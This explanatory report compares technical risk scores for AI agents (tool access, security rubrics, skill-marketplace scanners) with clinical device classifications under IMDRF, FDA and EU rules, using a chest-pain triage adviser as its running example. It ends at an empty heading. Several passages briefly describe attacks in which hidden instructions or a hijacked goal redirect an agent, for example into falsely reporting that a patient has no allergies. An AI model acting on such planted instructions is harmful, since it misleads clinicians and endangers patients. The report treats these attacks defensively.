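# Whether technical risk measures such as tool access capture the clinical risk of AI agents

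## What are technical risk and clinical risk in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a task over several steps. People who rate agents for risk usually start with technical properties: which data an agent can read, which systems it can change, and how much it can do without approval. In medicine, judging agents by these properties can be misleading about which one could do more harm. Suppose a clinic uses two agents. One only produces text. A nurse on the phone types in what a caller reports, and the agent asks follow-up questions, then advises that the caller's chest pain can wait until tomorrow. The other agent can add, move and delete appointments in the hospital calendar. The scheduling agent has more permissions, but its mistakes usually lead to a wasted trip, although deleting a cancer follow-up would be much worse. If the nurse follows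 wrong advice about chest pain, a person having a heart attack stays at home.

Nurses already use software that does a similar job to the chest-pain adviser. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* covers calls that a nurse phone line passed to an emergency physician after decision-support software had recommended how urgently each caller needed care. Across 15,196 calls, the physicians agreed with the software in 56%, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. If the physicians were right, the software mostly erred towards caution, but the 1,517 calls in which they raised the urgency are worrying. The 10% is not a general error rate for the software, because a second opinion is not a medical outcome and the figures cover only calls that reached a physician.

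### Agents, tools, permissions and skills

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* is looser about tools, which an agent uses as needed.

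In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: steps whose results steer later steps, calls to outside tools, memory of the task between steps, or several modules that divide the work. They excluded systems that answer a single question and stop. The chest-pain adviser qualifies even without tools, because each reply from the nurse shapes its next question. This wide definition suits medicine because one that required tools would exclude the advisers whose risk is in dispute.

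A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to search a database, send a message or book a slot. Permissions determine what the tool can do. The same record-lookup tool might run under an account that can open every chart in the hospital or only those on one ward, and that may or may not be able to save changes. An agent's *tool access* is the set of operations it may perform on outside systems. An agent is *read-only* if it can retrieve information but cannot change, send or delete anything.

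An *agent skill* is a folder of reusable written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a type of task. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, at startup the agent loads only each skill's name and short description, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). It loads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens any other files only when it needs them.

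A clinic could write a skill containing its own rules for sorting chest-pain calls, and that skill might need no permissions. *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling skills, points out that a skill can shape what an agent reads and how it reasons, as well as what it may do. One wrong threshold in the clinic's skill could therefore distort the advice for every caller, and a scan for dangerous commands would not detect the error.

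### How an agent's output reaches a patient

An AI agent can physically affect a patient in three ways: through a clinician, through the patient's own choices, or by acting directly in a record or ordering system.

Hospitals already use the clinician route. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine emergency departments in Shanghai that were piloting the same triage software. The software extracts vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses the patient's main complaint and recommends one of four urgency levels to the nurse. A nurse who checks the recommendation can catch an error before it affects the patient, but people tend to accept automated advice without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* argues that nurses increasingly confirm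 a decision the algorithm has already made, though it is a commentary on the profession and doesn't measure how often this happens.

When patients ask an AI for advice themselves, there may be nobody with medical training involved. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Many of those exchanges are single questions to a chatbot and would not count as agent use, but the advice still goes straight to the patient. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test scenario in which the chatbot ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

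The same model can also carry a different risk depending on who uses it, because the patient supplies the facts. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses an experiment in which language models gave accurate triage advice on their own, but much less accurate advice when real people provided the information. Some of those people left things out or misread the first answer.

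Tool access matters most when it lets an agent act directly. An agent that can place a drug order or write in a chart can affect care before anyone has looked at its output. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, separates risks in a clinical agent's planning, such as mishandling a reason not to give a drug, from risks in its actions, such as unsafe order entry. The same mistake may underlie both, but when the agent enters the order itself, a clinician may not get the chance to catch it.

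A participant in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) worried about AI that documents patients' histories and puts them straight into permanent records without human oversight. Over enough patients, the participant expected "terrible mistakes" that would severely affect lives. This is one person's forecast, not a recorded incident, but a false or missing allergy could stay in the chart until another doctor relies on it. The harm would then result from both the AI's direct action in writing to the record and the doctor's reliance on what it wrote.

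### What the two kinds of risk refer to

*Technical risk* is the potential for damage that comes from an agent's technical properties, such as its data access and its power to change systems. A *technical risk score* rates an agent on those properties. *Clinical risk* is the probability and severity of harm to patients from using a system in a given setting. It can differ between settings even when the agent's software and permissions are the same. For example, the mistakes of an agent that advises patients will do less harm where a doctor calls back every chest-pain patient within ten minutes than on a night line with nobody else on duty.

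In England, health IT systems must undergo a clinical risk assessment before they are used in patient care. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the two mandatory standards that require this. They cover clinical decision support as well as electronic patient records, so software that only gives advice must also be assessed. Both standards were under review in 2026, with a consultation that ran until 11 September, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, the official listing for DCB0129.

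Technical measures are appealing because they are easier to obtain. An engineer can list an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but finding out how often its output hurts someone means following its use on real patients. Ardic (2026), in a short review of clinical AI agents, found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

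People often conflate an agent's tool access, its autonomy and its influence on decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the first two. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities. One of its examples is an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has very little tool access and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools could still have low autonomy if it kept stopping to ask its user for feedback.

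Neither property settles how strongly an agent's output bears on what a clinician or patient decides. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare*, who examined 557 public healthcare skills, labelled that influence separately because clinical consequences can arise even where tool access and delegated action are limited. Some invented examples show how freely the properties vary:

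| Agent | Tool access | Autonomy | Influence on health decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-pain adviser | None | Low: it responds when the nurse asks | High |
| Scheduling agent | Can change the calendar | High, if it edits without asking | Usually low |
| Agent that prepares drug orders for a doctor to sign | Can place orders after approval | Low | High |
| Agent that merges duplicate address records overnight | Can change records | High | Close to none |

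Some frameworks deliberately combine the properties. *VITAL* (2026), which covers agents in drug development and clinical trials, uses a ten-level scale of "base" risk that rises with autonomy, influence on the workflow and potential consequences together. Its concept of autonomy includes every action the agent could plausibly take through its tools, credentials and network connections if controls failed. Including those actions is a sensible precaution, and later steps adjust the base level. But a hospital cannot tell from the level alone which of the properties put the agent there, and the remedy depends on which ones did. Cutting permissions would greatly reduce the risk from the overnight record-merger, but it would not make the chest-pain adviser any safer because that agent has no permissions.

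### How a stand-in measure can fail

Tool access, or a score based mainly on it, can stand in for clinical risk only if it ranks agents roughly as a direct measurement of patient harm would. The ranking has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand, such as which agents need a clinician's review before release. The measure can fail by ranking agents in the wrong order, by omitting a route to harm, or by being used for a purpose it was not built for.

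A scale can score advice and still rank agents' clinical risk in the wrong order. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores agents in finance, and one component is an impact score from 1 to 10 for the worst financial or operational harm a wrong output could cause. Information retrieval alone scores 1, recommendations to a human with consequential authority score 5, and direct write access to a trading system or credit engine without human confirmation scores 10. That order is plausible for a bank. A clinic that used the same benchmarks would give the chest-pain adviser a 5 and could easily score an unsupervised scheduling agent higher, because the scheduling agent writes to a live system.

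Other scales have no place for advice. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, had a language model act as a security auditor and grade published skills. Their lowest level, "safe", covers read-only work on public or non-sensitive data, and the next covers reading private data. The third, "moderate", covers limited and generally reversible changes, such as adding a calendar event. "Critical" covers actions like moving money, destroying data or running arbitrary commands. The harms in the rubric are leaks, spam, clutter, lost money, lost data and hijacked systems, and do not include harm to a person who acts on wrong text. The scheduling agent would therefore rate as at least moderate, while the chest-pain adviser would rate as safe, or as a privacy risk if it could open the caller's record. Because the rubric omits harm from advice, it ranks the two agents wrongly for clinical risk.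 A scale that graded only advice could also mislead, since it would overlook an agent that places orders without being asked.

Security scores exist to protect data and systems, and they were used in medicine before AI agents. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a flaw should be recorded as a vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality (roughly, who can read the data), integrity (whether someone can tamper with it) or availability (whether the system stays up). Bad advice from an agent that nobody has attacked affects none of these. Security does still matter to patients. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) notes that a compromised agent could alter records or misroute care as well as leak information.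 The same paper argues that once AI systems recommend actions, the central question shifts from who controls the data to who is accountable for a wrong decision, which CVSS was never meant to address.

CVSS came out of enterprise IT and, according to MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, does not adequately reflect the clinical environment or the potential effects on patient safety. Makers of medical devices used it anyway because it gave them a common language with hospitals and security researchers. MITRE, a research organisation under contract to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote a set of structured questions to guide the scoring. According to MITRE, the FDA qualified it as a development tool in October 2020.

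The evidence behind that decision is modest. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* reports that manufacturers rescored only six known vulnerabilities with the new questions, and that three moved to a different severity band, two down and one up. The bands moved because the teams reconsidered how far a flaw could spread and which data it affected, and nobody checked the new scores against harm to patients. Under the rubric, a separate, safety-oriented hazard analysis may be necessary if an answer suggests that a patient could be harmed.

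## What do technical risk scores for agents measure?

Technical risk scores for AI agents mostly measure how much damage an agent could do to data, money and computer systems. Some are based only on the operations an agent can perform. Others also include how closely people supervise the agent and how far a mistake could spread. A few have a field for the consequences of a wrong output. A hospital could in principle enter harm to patients there, but the rest of the formula may limit how much that entry changes the final score.

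### A four-level rubric for agent skills

The simplest of these scores is the security rubric that Ling and colleagues applied to published agent skills. It has four levels, and each comes with examples and a description of the possible damage:

| Level | What the skill can do | Examples | Damage named |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, safe | Read public or non-sensitive data | Checking the weather, searching Wikipedia, coding style guides | None |
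| L1, privacy risk | Read personal or private data | Reading emails, calendar entries or local files | Leaked information |
| L2, moderate risk | Make limited or generally reversible changes | Adding a calendar event, setting an alarm | Annoyance, spam, minor clutter |
| L3, critical risk | Move money, destroy data, change logins or system settings, run arbitrary code | Transferring money, deleting a database table, changing a password | Financial loss, permanent data loss, account takeover, outsiders running code on the system |

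None of these is an injury to a person. In the rubric, L0 means no expected side effects. That is reasonable for a currency converter, but a skill containing a clinic's rules for chest-pain calls would get the same rating.

Under the rubric's worst-case rule, the auditor must assign the highest level that fits the worst possible outcome if the skill is misused or hijacked, or if the model hallucinates. This makes the rubric cautious about operations, so a skill that mostly reads files but can also run system commands is rated L3. The rule does little to account for bad advice, because no level describes a patient's death. An auditor who took "worst possible outcome" literally might still rate a medical skill L3, but would have to stretch that level's definition.

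Ling and colleagues collected 40,285 skills from the public marketplace skills.sh, finishing on 5 February 2026. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read each skill's name, description and main instruction file, and rated 54% of the skills L0, 5% L1, 30% L2 and 9% L3 (the published figures add up to 98%). Neither of the paper's two stated limitations concerns the accuracy of these ratings. The percentages therefore reflect how one model read the skills' instructions and don't measure how often the skills caused damage.

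The results by category reflect the rubric's focus on operations. Software engineering had the largest share at L3, 14%, while 46% of productivity tools were at L2 because they send messages or edit calendars and documents. Content creation was rated safest, with 75% at L0, and Ling and colleagues explain that its outputs are mainly drafts or media. In a hospital, a draft might be a patient's discharge instructions, where a wrong dose could do a lot of harm.

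The paper also prints dozens of the model's reasons for choosing L3. They include exposed passwords, payments, deleted records and compromised systems. For a game skill that can revive dead players, the reason given was financial loss or abuse. Xu, Li and colleagues later used the same four levels in their study of healthcare skills.

### Scores that combine several properties

*Recursive Governance*, the framework for agents in finance, combines its impact score (*I*, from 1 to 10) with autonomy (*A*, from 1 to 5) and tool access. At an autonomy score of 1, a person approves every action. At 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At 3, a person reviews the logs daily. At 4, people see only the exceptions, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

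The tool score, *T*, adds up a weight for each tool the agent has. A tool that reads internal data counts 0.5 and one that reads from an outside service counts 1. A tool that makes reversible changes counts 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade, counts 5. The total stops at 20. The overall risk score is then:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the highest-risk group. Those scoring at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

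The cap on the tool score prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the result. The paper's example is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools. Without the cap, adding its tool weights to *I × A* would give it 32, close to the scores of the most dangerous agents, but the capped formula gives it 9.2. Tools can contribute at most 8 points, so they can never lift an agent out of Tier 3 by themselves. The cap also applies to dangerous tools, and four tools for irreversible actions are enough to reach it. The score depends much more on impact and autonomy, which together contribute up to 30 of the 38 points.

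A hospital could count patient harm in *I*, which the paper limits to financial or operational harm, and give the chest-pain adviser a 10. The nurse decides what to do on every call, so *A* is 1, and the agent has no tools, so its score would be 0.6 × 10 × 1 = 6. Even with the maximum tool score, it would reach only 14 and stay in Tier 3. Under this formula, an agent whose user approves everything can never leave the lowest-risk tier, however deadly its mistakes could be. Multiplying impact by autonomy makes sense if approval catches most errors. But if nurses tend to accept what the software recommends, the formula lowers the score far too much.

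The result is very different if the same adviser talks to patients directly and nobody reviews its answers. Its autonomy would then be 5, and an impact of 10 under the wider definition would give a score of 30, in Tier 1. Under the current definition, its impact would probably stay at 5, for a score of 15.0, just below the cutoff for Tier 2. Adding a single tool for reading internal data would move it into Tier 2. Widening the definition of impact would therefore help a hospital identify dangerous unsupervised advice.

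These thresholds are a design proposal. The paper demonstrates them on 17 simulated agents and notes that a real organisation would need to calibrate the tool cap against its own operational data.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cover more properties. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- **Independence and decisions:** autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions form chains or continuous loops, and its control over other agents.
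- **Actions:** its authority to act, how many systems it reaches, how widely harm could spread ("blast radius"), and whether its actions can be undone.
- **Data:** how long it keeps memory, how sensitive its data is, whether harm could build up from combined information, and how many routes data has out of the system.

ARC numbers its tiers in the opposite order from *Recursive Governance*, so Tier 3 is the highest risk. An agent goes into Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or if it operates with full autonomy. It goes into Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1. The framework also calculates an average to help separate low from medium risk, but the average can exceed 1 only if at least one dimension does, which already rules out Tier 1, so in practice the highest score decides the tier.

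Liu and colleagues give a typical tool-using agent 25 points out of 36, an average of 2.08, and put it in Tier 3. The agent scores 3 on system reach and on routes for data to leave because it can call outside services.

Decision support systems are also in Tier 3, and one example given is tools that advise physicians. This type scores only 17 points. Its authority to act gets a 1, the score for anything "read-only or advisory". It reaches Tier 3 solely because some of these systems handle regulated data, such as medical records. Tier 3 would suit a clinic in one respect, since its controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. But if nurses typed in symptoms without identifying the caller, and the assessor scored the data as non-sensitive, no dimension would score above 2. The tool would then drop to Tier 2, even though its advice would be just as dangerous.

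ARC describes blast radius as the "scale of potential harm", which could include injury as well as financial or operational harm. But its levels measure how widely harm could spread, not how severe it could be. Harm to a single user scores 1, so an error that kills one patient could get the lowest score. The reversibility dimension covers whether an agent's actions can be undone, but an agent that only gives advice may not have taken any.

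Physical danger affects ARC's ratings of robots and vehicles, which score 3 on blast radius and reversibility because they work in safety-critical settings and can take irreversible actions. One hospital could apply the same reasoning to medical advice, but another using the same rubric might not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently, and one of their own examples seems to conflict with the rubric. They give agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, although the rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would move these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

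### Permissions and autonomy in OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, treats permissions and autonomy as factors that make other failures worse. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) describes hidden instructions that redirect agents, agents that use legitimate tools destructively, and leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. One of the list's principles is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

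The guidance does include the risk that people trust an agent too much. In TechRepublic's account, this is the last step in a chain that starts when someone hijacks the agent's goal and continues through misused tools and spreading failures. But a nurse could just as easily trust a wrong answer from an agent that nobody has attacked.

OWASP also has a scoring system for agent security, AIVSS, which was at version 0.8 in 2026. It starts with a security flaw's CVSS severity score and adds to it based on ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. These include autonomy, tools, memory, unpredictability, and the ability to take on different identities or modify itself. The reasoning is that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable agent. For example, a database flaw might be serious in a passive reporting tool, but much worse in an agent that can read the database and email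 its contents to a competitor.

An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a human is always in the loop, and 0 for tools if it has only read-only tools or no outside access. The chest-pain adviser would score 0 on both. It might get points for other factors, such as reasoning that is hard to inspect, but those points only increase the severity of an existing security flaw. Wrong advice from an adviser that is working as designed is not a security flaw, so it gets no score, as with CVSS.

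AIVSS ranks tool misuse first among its ten core risks. The category covers ordinary mistakes, such as poor reasoning and misread tool results, as well as attacks. It would include an agent that misread a lab result and then ordered the wrong drug.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, has a simpler version, the *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, with three levels: Copilot, Specialist and Prime Mover. A Copilot is an assistant that works under human oversight, can take only heavily constrained actions and is not allowed to execute code. A Specialist has significant autonomy within a defined domain and can use powerful tools. Most agents that only give advice in clinical settings would be Copilots, whether they suggest a diagnosis or a better time for a meeting.

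### What skill marketplaces check

Clinics and developers can download skills from public marketplaces, several of which run checks of their own. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Skill Market*, compared four of them. ClawHub has the most detailed security checks. It uses the malware scanner VirusTotal and a scanner from Nvidia that looks for malicious patterns, hidden instructions and excessive permissions. A language model then judges five further points:

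- whether the skill's abilities match its stated purpose
- whether its instructions stay within that purpose
- whether it installs safely
- whether it requests only the passwords and other credentials it needs
- whether its privileges, and its ability to keep running, are reasonable

SkillHub rates security alongside qualities such as practicality, clarity and output quality. SkillNet's safety rating covers operational risks and resistance to manipulation. The fourth marketplace, SkillsMP, provides no evaluation data. None of the four lists a clinical check. SkillHub's rating for output quality comes closest, but a clear, well-organised answer about chest pain can still be wrong.

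Cao and colleagues studied software engineering skills, so their results may not carry over to medical ones. On ClawHub, only 23% of those skills got a clean result for keeping instructions within scope, and only 33% got one for credentials. A medical skill could get a clean result on every point and still give incorrect advice.

A bad result doesn't necessarily get a skill removed from a marketplace either. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, examined 26,502 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found that the platform's own signals marked more than 30% as suspicious or malicious. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the same marketplace in June and found 61,990 listed skills with usable results from all three of its scanners. At least one scanner had flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three had flagged only 446.

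Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, to find out which scanner was right. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates might differ across the whole marketplace. The reviewers were looking for threats to "privacy, integrity, finance, or similar stakes", which are mainly security concerns, so even they could have passed a skill with a dangerously wrong dosing rule.

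### The case for scoring what an agent can do

Despite these gaps, technical scores are quick to obtain, and automated tools can do much of the scoring. The marketplace that Ling and colleagues studied grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days, with 8,857 added on a single day. No panel of clinicians could have reviewed them at that rate, but a language model could at least identify the skills that move money or delete records.

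Automated reading still makes many errors, though. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could identify risks in skills from their instruction files. The model scored 0.409 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed risks and false alarms. Adding a structured summary of each skill's actions and resources raised this to 0.509, a useful improvement. Hu and colleagues did better on a simpler task, using the information available when a developer submits a skill to predict whether ClawHub would label it suspicious. Their best classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those labels come from scanners that often disagree with each other.

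An agent's powers can also differ from those its skills request. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged operations, such as network access or running system commands, in 85% of the skills they could read. They note that the same skill can have different powers on different host systems, because each host decides which tools are available. A hospital that wants to know an agent's tool access should therefore check both the agent's instructions and the permissions on the account it runs under.

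The strongest argument for measuring tool access is that permissions limit what an agent can do, however its language model behaves. If the hospital's ordering system rejects every order from an agent's account, the agent can't place one through that account, even if it misunderstands a request or an attacker takes control of it. Accuracy tests don't provide the same assurance, because an agent that answered correctly a thousand times might still fail on the next case or follow a malicious instruction.

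This is a good reason for a hospital to keep an agent's permissions narrow. An attacker who took over a read-only agent might be able to leak patients' records, but couldn't use it to delete an allergy from a chart. The attacker could still make the agent tell a doctor that the patient had no allergies, and the doctor's own account would have permission to order a drug the patient was allergic to.

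## How do clinical classifications rank software that gives advice?

Medical device regulators class software mainly by what people use its information for and how ill the patient is. An agent that can't change records can therefore still be classed as high-risk. Older rules for software built into medical equipment focused on physical harm, for example from the energy a machine sends into the body. Those rules did not suit medical software well once it began to run on ordinary phones and computers.

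The best-known scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as a program that analyses heart rate data to help a doctor diagnose an irregular rhythm. US and EU regulators both refer to the scheme, though it isn't law.

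### The IMDRF matrix

A product's category depends on how significant its information is to a health decision and how serious the patient's situation is.

Software *informs* clinical management if its output won't trigger any immediate or near-term action, for example when it lists treatment options or gathers facts about a drug. Software *drives* clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. IMDRF's examples include triage, help with a diagnosis and spotting early signs of disease. Software *treats or diagnoses* if people or machines will act on its output immediately or in the near term, for example when it delivers therapy through another device or detects a disease.

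A situation is *critical* if accurate or timely care is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a *serious* situation, good care matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or lasting harm, but survival doesn't normally depend on the timing of treatment. *Non-serious* situations involve slow, predictable conditions that need only minor treatment.

| What the software's output does | In a non-serious situation | In a serious situation | In a critical situation |
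|---|---|---|---|
| Informs care | I | I | II |
| Drives care | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest potential impact. A product intended for several kinds of situation goes into the highest category that applies to any of them.

The chest-pain adviser is in category III because it does triage, which drives clinical management, and a possible heart attack is a critical situation. If it told the nurse that the caller was having a heart attack, it would be diagnosing and would move up to category IV. One of IMDRF's examples, a program that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later, is in category I. That program has more tool access than the adviser, because it saves data, but it is two categories lower.

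The scheduling agent has no category because booking appointments is not a medical purpose. That is reasonable for most bookings, but it also means the matrix has no rating for an agent that might delete a cancer follow-up appointment.

In its matrix, IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical if people without medical training use the software without professional support. Its own examples don't apply this rule very clearly. For example, it puts a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out an insulin dose before a meal in category II, on the grounds that treatment is not normally time-critical. If patients used the calculator without professional support, the rule would move it to category III. The FDA uses almost the same example in its guidance on decision support, but says the calculator does support time-critical decisions.

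IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix. It describes "information-related hazards", such as late, inappropriate or wrong information, and recommends that assessors consider indirect as well as direct harm. It also describes four degrees of autonomy, ranging from output that a user considers when making a decision to output that affects care without any user stepping in. The chest-pain adviser would have the lowest degree of autonomy, but an assessor would still have to consider what happens when its advice is wrong.

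### When advice software is not a device in the US

In the US, software that advises clinicians may not count as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, lab results or clinical guidelines.
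3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out the agency's current position. It makes a minor correction to the 6 January version, which replaced guidance from 2022. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to oversee.

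The January revision relaxed the third criterion. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid oversight. The FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to fail the criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

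The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing.

In two of the agency's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies and gives a doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, for cancer in one case and depression in the other. The cancer program also gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and displays drug warnings. The agency counts only the depression program as a device, because it leaves these out. The two programs might give equally good recommendations, but only the cancer program's user could check them properly.

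Letting clinicians check the advice can prevent mistakes. In the Mount Sinai scenario where ChatGPT Health identified early respiratory failure but advised waiting, a clinician who read the explanation could have noticed the contradiction. But the criterion only requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, so an agent could meet it even if the clinicians using it rarely opened the supporting studies.

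Urgency can rule out the exemption, however well the software explains its recommendation. The FDA thinks that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test can qualify for the exemption, but a version that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. The agency similarly distinguishes software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain from software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury.

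The chest-pain adviser would therefore probably be a device. A registered nurse counts as a health professional under the guidance, and typed symptoms count as medical information, but the decision is too urgent for the software to be exempt. If the adviser spoke directly to patients, it would also fail the third criterion, because software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The FDA might still choose, under its other policies, not to enforce the rules against some software for patients.

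None of the four criteria directly concerns an agent's permissions. Many agents with dangerous tool access would still count as devices, because an agent that placed drug orders by itself would be doing more than supporting a professional's decision. However, the criteria only separate devices from other software and don't rank the products within either group.

### Rule 11 and the AI Act in the EU

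The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III, and its Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, explains that software that monitors the body is in IIa, or in IIb if changes in the vital signs it tracks could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

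Developers can certify class I software themselves, but any higher class requires a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that under the current rule virtually no medical device software is in class I.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11, modelled on the IMDRF matrix. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official, Al Khayat, said the aim was to match classes to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. She also said it was "very complicated" to put a matrix into words.

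The draft bears her out. Software would start in class I and move up as follows:

| Proposed class | Situations that put software there |
|---|---|
| III | Critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible decline |
| IIb | Serious situation with a risk of serious decline or surgery, or driving clinical management in a critical situation |
| IIa | Non-serious situation, or driving clinical management in a serious situation, or informing it in a critical or serious one |

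If software for non-serious conditions goes into class IIa, it is hard to see what remains in class I. Gleiss Lutz raises this concern, as does COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). The draft is stricter than the IMDRF matrix on software that informs care in a serious situation, which IMDRF puts in its lowest category.

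COCIR points out that the entries overlap and that the highest applicable class prevails. The chest-pain adviser drives clinical management in a critical situation, which suggests class IIb. But on a literal reading it belongs in class III, because its output concerns a situation with a risk of death. If the highest class always applies, software that drives management and software that diagnoses fall in the same class in critical cases.

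The existing Rule 11 applies until the new rule becomes law, which had not happened by early December 2026. Parliament's health committee had approved the wider revision and largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). EU health ministers had agreed a common position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

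A device's class also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Moving an AI adviser from class IIa to class I could therefore remove both the independent assessment and the high-risk duties, which include risk management, documentation, logging and human oversight.

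The Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of these duties. Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026, but agreed to let the Commission limit the Act's application where device law already gives equivalent protection (Gleiss Lutz). The resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley) and moved the deadline for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Before the amendment was final, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the two laws to be reconciled mainly through the revision of the device rules. Developers of medical AI therefore know that they face high-risk duties, but not yet how much of the AI Act will apply to them.

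### Tiers for healthcare agents

In their survey of healthcare agents, Xu and colleagues also propose four tiers specifically for AI agents: R0 for administrative work, R1 for patient information, R2 for decision support, and R3 for direct or time-critical uses. The scheduling agent would be in R0. The chest-pain adviser supports a decision, which suggests R2, but the urgency of a possible heart attack would put it in R3.

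These tiers are easier to apply than the IMDRF matrix, because a hospital usually knows whether an agent does administrative work or supports decisions. They are also cruder: an agent that explains a migraine leaflet and one that explains how to take a blood thinner both give patient information, but a mistake about the blood thinner could be fatal. The IMDRF matrix would help to separate them because it takes the patient's condition into account.

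### The dispute over lighter regulation

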